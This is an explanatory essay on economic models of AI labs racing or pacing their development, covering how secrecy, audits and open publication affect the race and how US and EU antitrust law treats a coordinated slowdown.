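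Delay makes pacing harder to start. A pause does not remove the danger from existing models, so firms whose capabilities are ahead of safety remain at risk while safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.12 and the same invented numbers, two firms that are level will wait only if safety can catch up within about five and a half months. With a hazard of 0.2, the limit is about 19 months. If catching up would take longer, they keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice growth and still leave them exposed. The attacks of July 2026 suggest that capability had already got ahead of safety. Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, but in this model pacing is easiest to start before the gap opens.

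A hazard of 0.1 is also high. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the total chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent. Even 10 percent spread over five years is only about 2 percent a year, well within the range where only racing is stable. Faster progress on safety would help, because the threshold falls to 0.02 at *g* = 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit, so a company that also cared about harm to other people, such as one whose leaders truly fear human extinction, should be willing to pace at a lower hazard.

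### Why secrecy hurts here

Pacing lasts in the middle region because each firm would notice and respond if the other sped up. Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when a firm's newest models stay hidden until it deploys them. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.12, a company that cheats gets 4.5, the value of joint racing, if its rival notices at once. Its payoff rises the longer its models stay hidden. If they stay hidden for more than about 2.4 years, the payoff exceeds 5, the value of pacing, and pacing breaks down. This limit is about six months when the hazard is 0.105 and about seven and a half years when it is 0.14. Above 0.15, pacing can survive any delay in detection.

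AI companies grow much faster than the firms in this example, so their time limits could be much shorter. If profits, discounting and the hazard all ran ten times as fast, the six months would become less than three weeks, and the 2.4 years would become about three months. Real developers keep models internal for months, so secrecy could matter even away from the lower threshold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

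The model understates one danger of secrecy, because hidden AI systems in it cause no harm until a firm deploys them. About 95 percent of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's competitors were exposed to that danger before they could have known the research model existed.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams could become more dangerous when they knew more about each other's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a team that learns it is level with a rival can cut corners without the rival responding. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, so the two results are compatible.

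Both effects could operate in a real race. An evaluator who published each company's exact capabilities would make cheating harder, but would also show two companies when they were nearly tied. An evaluator who reported only whether each company had stayed within an agreed limit would give competitors most of the information they need to respond, while revealing less that would tempt them to speed up. The older result is probably the better guide near the end of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

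### What keeps three labs racing

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, the economist Li Gan estimates how much faster competing labs move than they would under a common rule. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Slower research usually gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI models become more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

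In the main scenario, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

Two forces make the labs go faster than that rule would allow. The first is the contest for commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. It wins only at the others' expense, so the labs gain nothing as a group. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab's haste puts the value of all three labs at risk, but the lab considers only what it could lose itself.

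The model gives a hurdle for one more month of delay, which is the reduction in total hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) that would persuade a lab to accept it. For a racing lab the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the hurdle has three parts:

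- 0.25 percentage points from impatience
- 0.5 from the hazard externality
- 7.5 from the contest

The total is about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, only impatience remains, so the labs would accept a month of delay for about one thirty-third of the reduction in hazard they would otherwise require. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each force. Its figure of 37 months comes from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

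| | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 percent. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm from its haste will hurry more for any given prize. Weakening either force would therefore help a great deal. An agreement to share the winnings, like the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied, would weaken the contest without limiting anyone's speed.

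### How much the numbers depend on assumptions

The 18 months and the 75 percent both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them judgements. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that real labs do.

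The results depend on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lasts about 48 months instead of 69 and lowers the chance to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest of any strength fits the assumed level of research, because the other forces alone push labs beyond it. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers are below that figure, although they don't assume a full-speed takeoff as the model does.

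In the main scenario, making the contest half as sensitive to a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and making it twice as sensitive raises it to 81 percent. Nobody has measured how much a head start helps in AI, so the conclusion that competing labs go faster than they would if they decided together is much more reliable than any estimate of how much faster.

The common rule in the main scenario is also far stricter than anything the developers have proposed. It leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt, and progress continues mainly because the supply of chips keeps doubling. A year's delay is within the range Amodei has called valuable, but in this model it would leave most of the danger. If the rule could delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

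### One careful lab, open research and audits

If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two slow down only part of the way, from 50 to 35 percent. They no longer have much reason to fear the careful lab, but they still have to beat each other. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. The careful lab's own chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. On the same numbers, finishing just six weeks late, as Anthropic might after its delay in November, lowers a lab's chance from 33 to 31 percent. But a slight slowdown barely affects competitors in the main scenario, and if the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response.

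Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This result depends largely on the assumption that labs choose only once, so they cannot retaliate when a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can retaliate, which sustains the slowdown. Which result applies to real companies depends mainly on how quickly they can see and respond to each other's moves.

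Open publication would slow the labs down without limiting their research. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan says real publication would fall short of this because labs might publish late or keep some work private, and foreign competitors could use what they published.

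Getting started is an even larger difficulty. A lab that published everything while its competitors published nothing would lose its lead and get nothing in return, so the labs would need to agree on openness as well as pace. Publishing dangerous capabilities could also help criminals, who are not included in the model.

The White House Accord calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does nothing to slow the race, though it could make it safer. If audits led every lab to raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would also raise their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because the lower danger would make speed more attractive. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the same safety spending under a common rule would bring it down to about 4 percent. Gan doesn't model how well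 the audits would work.

### What competition law forbids

The arrangements most likely to slow the race could also be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm they do. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are ordinarily among them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could condemn a joint pause *per se*, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

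A court might also refuse to accept safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's claim that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". But Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any deal. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe promotes competition and increases output, and is lawful as a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project.

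Even if Lawrence is right, a company's lawyers might still advise against signing because the company could face years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and lawsuits from customers and state governments that federal officials could not stop. The risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. The table applies Felstead's analysis and shows it alongside what the two economic models suggest.

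| Arrangement | Legal risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each company slows down by its own decision | Low | Small, unless rivals can see it and respond |
| Each company separately hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger a pause for all | Moderate | Larger, because the auditor supplies the evidence |
| The companies agree to pause together, with checks and penalties | High | Larger still |
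| A law requires all of them to pause | Very low | Largest, if the government enforces it |

Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more effective, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, finds the same problem in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI might lawfully decide on its own to stop competing with a safer project. Assisting that project, however, would presumably need the other company's consent, and the arrangement might count as an illegal agreement to limit output.

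Fudenberg and Koh's firms might avoid this because they never make an agreement, and each one only watches the other and responds. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said it is "not in itself unlawful" for companies to recognise their shared interests and price accordingly without an agreement. Firms that pace their development by watching each other could arguably have the same protection. But they also need to see each other's internal progress, and if competitors exchange information about unreleased models or launch dates, enforcers may take it as a sign of collusion. Publishing the information or giving it to an independent evaluator would probably be safer than exchanging it privately.

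European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement can escape the ban if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. AI developers would have to show that preventing a catastrophe counts as such a benefit.

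Clubic describes a European case in which competitors broke the law without fixing prices. Carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to go beyond what the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. The carmakers limited technical development in order to give the public less protection. AI developers who agreed to hold back capabilities until safeguards caught up would also be limiting technical development, but with the aim of protecting the public more.

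### What companies can already do together

Competition law allows a good deal of cooperation on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing risks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but neither the guidance nor the agreement commits them to a common pace of development.

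OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already public. Felstead thinks this limit may reflect fear of regulators. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to talk about it. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his comments alongside Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI and Anthropic may have had different conversations in mind, since sharing a way to stop a cyberattack is fairly safe under antitrust law but agreeing on release dates is not.

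American officials had drawn much the same line in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that their statement is a good precedent for sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences, but not necessarily for coordinating the pace of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act had also made joint research easier, by having courts apply the rule of reason and limiting successful plaintiffs to their actual losses. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it doesn't protect an agreement to pause development.

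Companies had less official guidance on working together in 2026 than two years before. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements as legally safe. They asked for ideas about new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article. In March, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (Eichelberger, 2026) reported that the Justice Department wanted to make its guidance more predictable. In April Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of its antitrust division, told Semafor that he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

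After the September call for pacing, officials were somewhat open to cooperation on safety but showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who by then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that existing law could accommodate safety work and that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security was already legal. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. It calls the exemption they wanted "broad", although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

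A meeting or new guidance would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say how they would view a specific plan. But these steps show only how federal officials intend to use their own powers. According to Mondaq, private plaintiffs could still sue, though a court might find the guidance persuasive.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the research act to allow restrictions on output if they demonstrably reduce a specific risk, last for a limited time and are subject to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts sharing information on cyber threats from antitrust law. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. It would also provide the enforcement that a voluntary agreement lacks.

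### Whom a slowdown would protect

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, objects to companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said in September, adding that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, argued that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers had similar doubts.

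The objection is serious even if the danger is real. Companies that help decide when a model is too dangerous to release also influence when a competitor's model can reach the market. A threshold that the leaders have just passed could hold back everyone behind them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing only when it is at least as profitable for them as racing. Companies in a cartel also restrain themselves because it pays, so outsiders can't tell from the restraint alone whether its purpose is safety.

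The form of the limit is better evidence of whether the companies are acting as a cartel. Suppose the leader has a capability of 10 and a challenger has 7. If each may add only 1 a year, the leader stays 3 ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. If neither may go beyond 10 until safety catches up, the challenger can close the gap while the leader waits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. A leader that accepts a cap like this gives up an advantage that a cartel would try to protect. Newcomers would still need a fair way to show that their models are safe, which is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to run the tests.

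An agreement would also be easier to defend if it left companies free to compete for customers. Gan distinguishes safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or sales. Under the common rule in Gan's model, labs shift computing power from research to serving customers, so people could get more use out of existing AI models but would wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show whether people would be better off overall.
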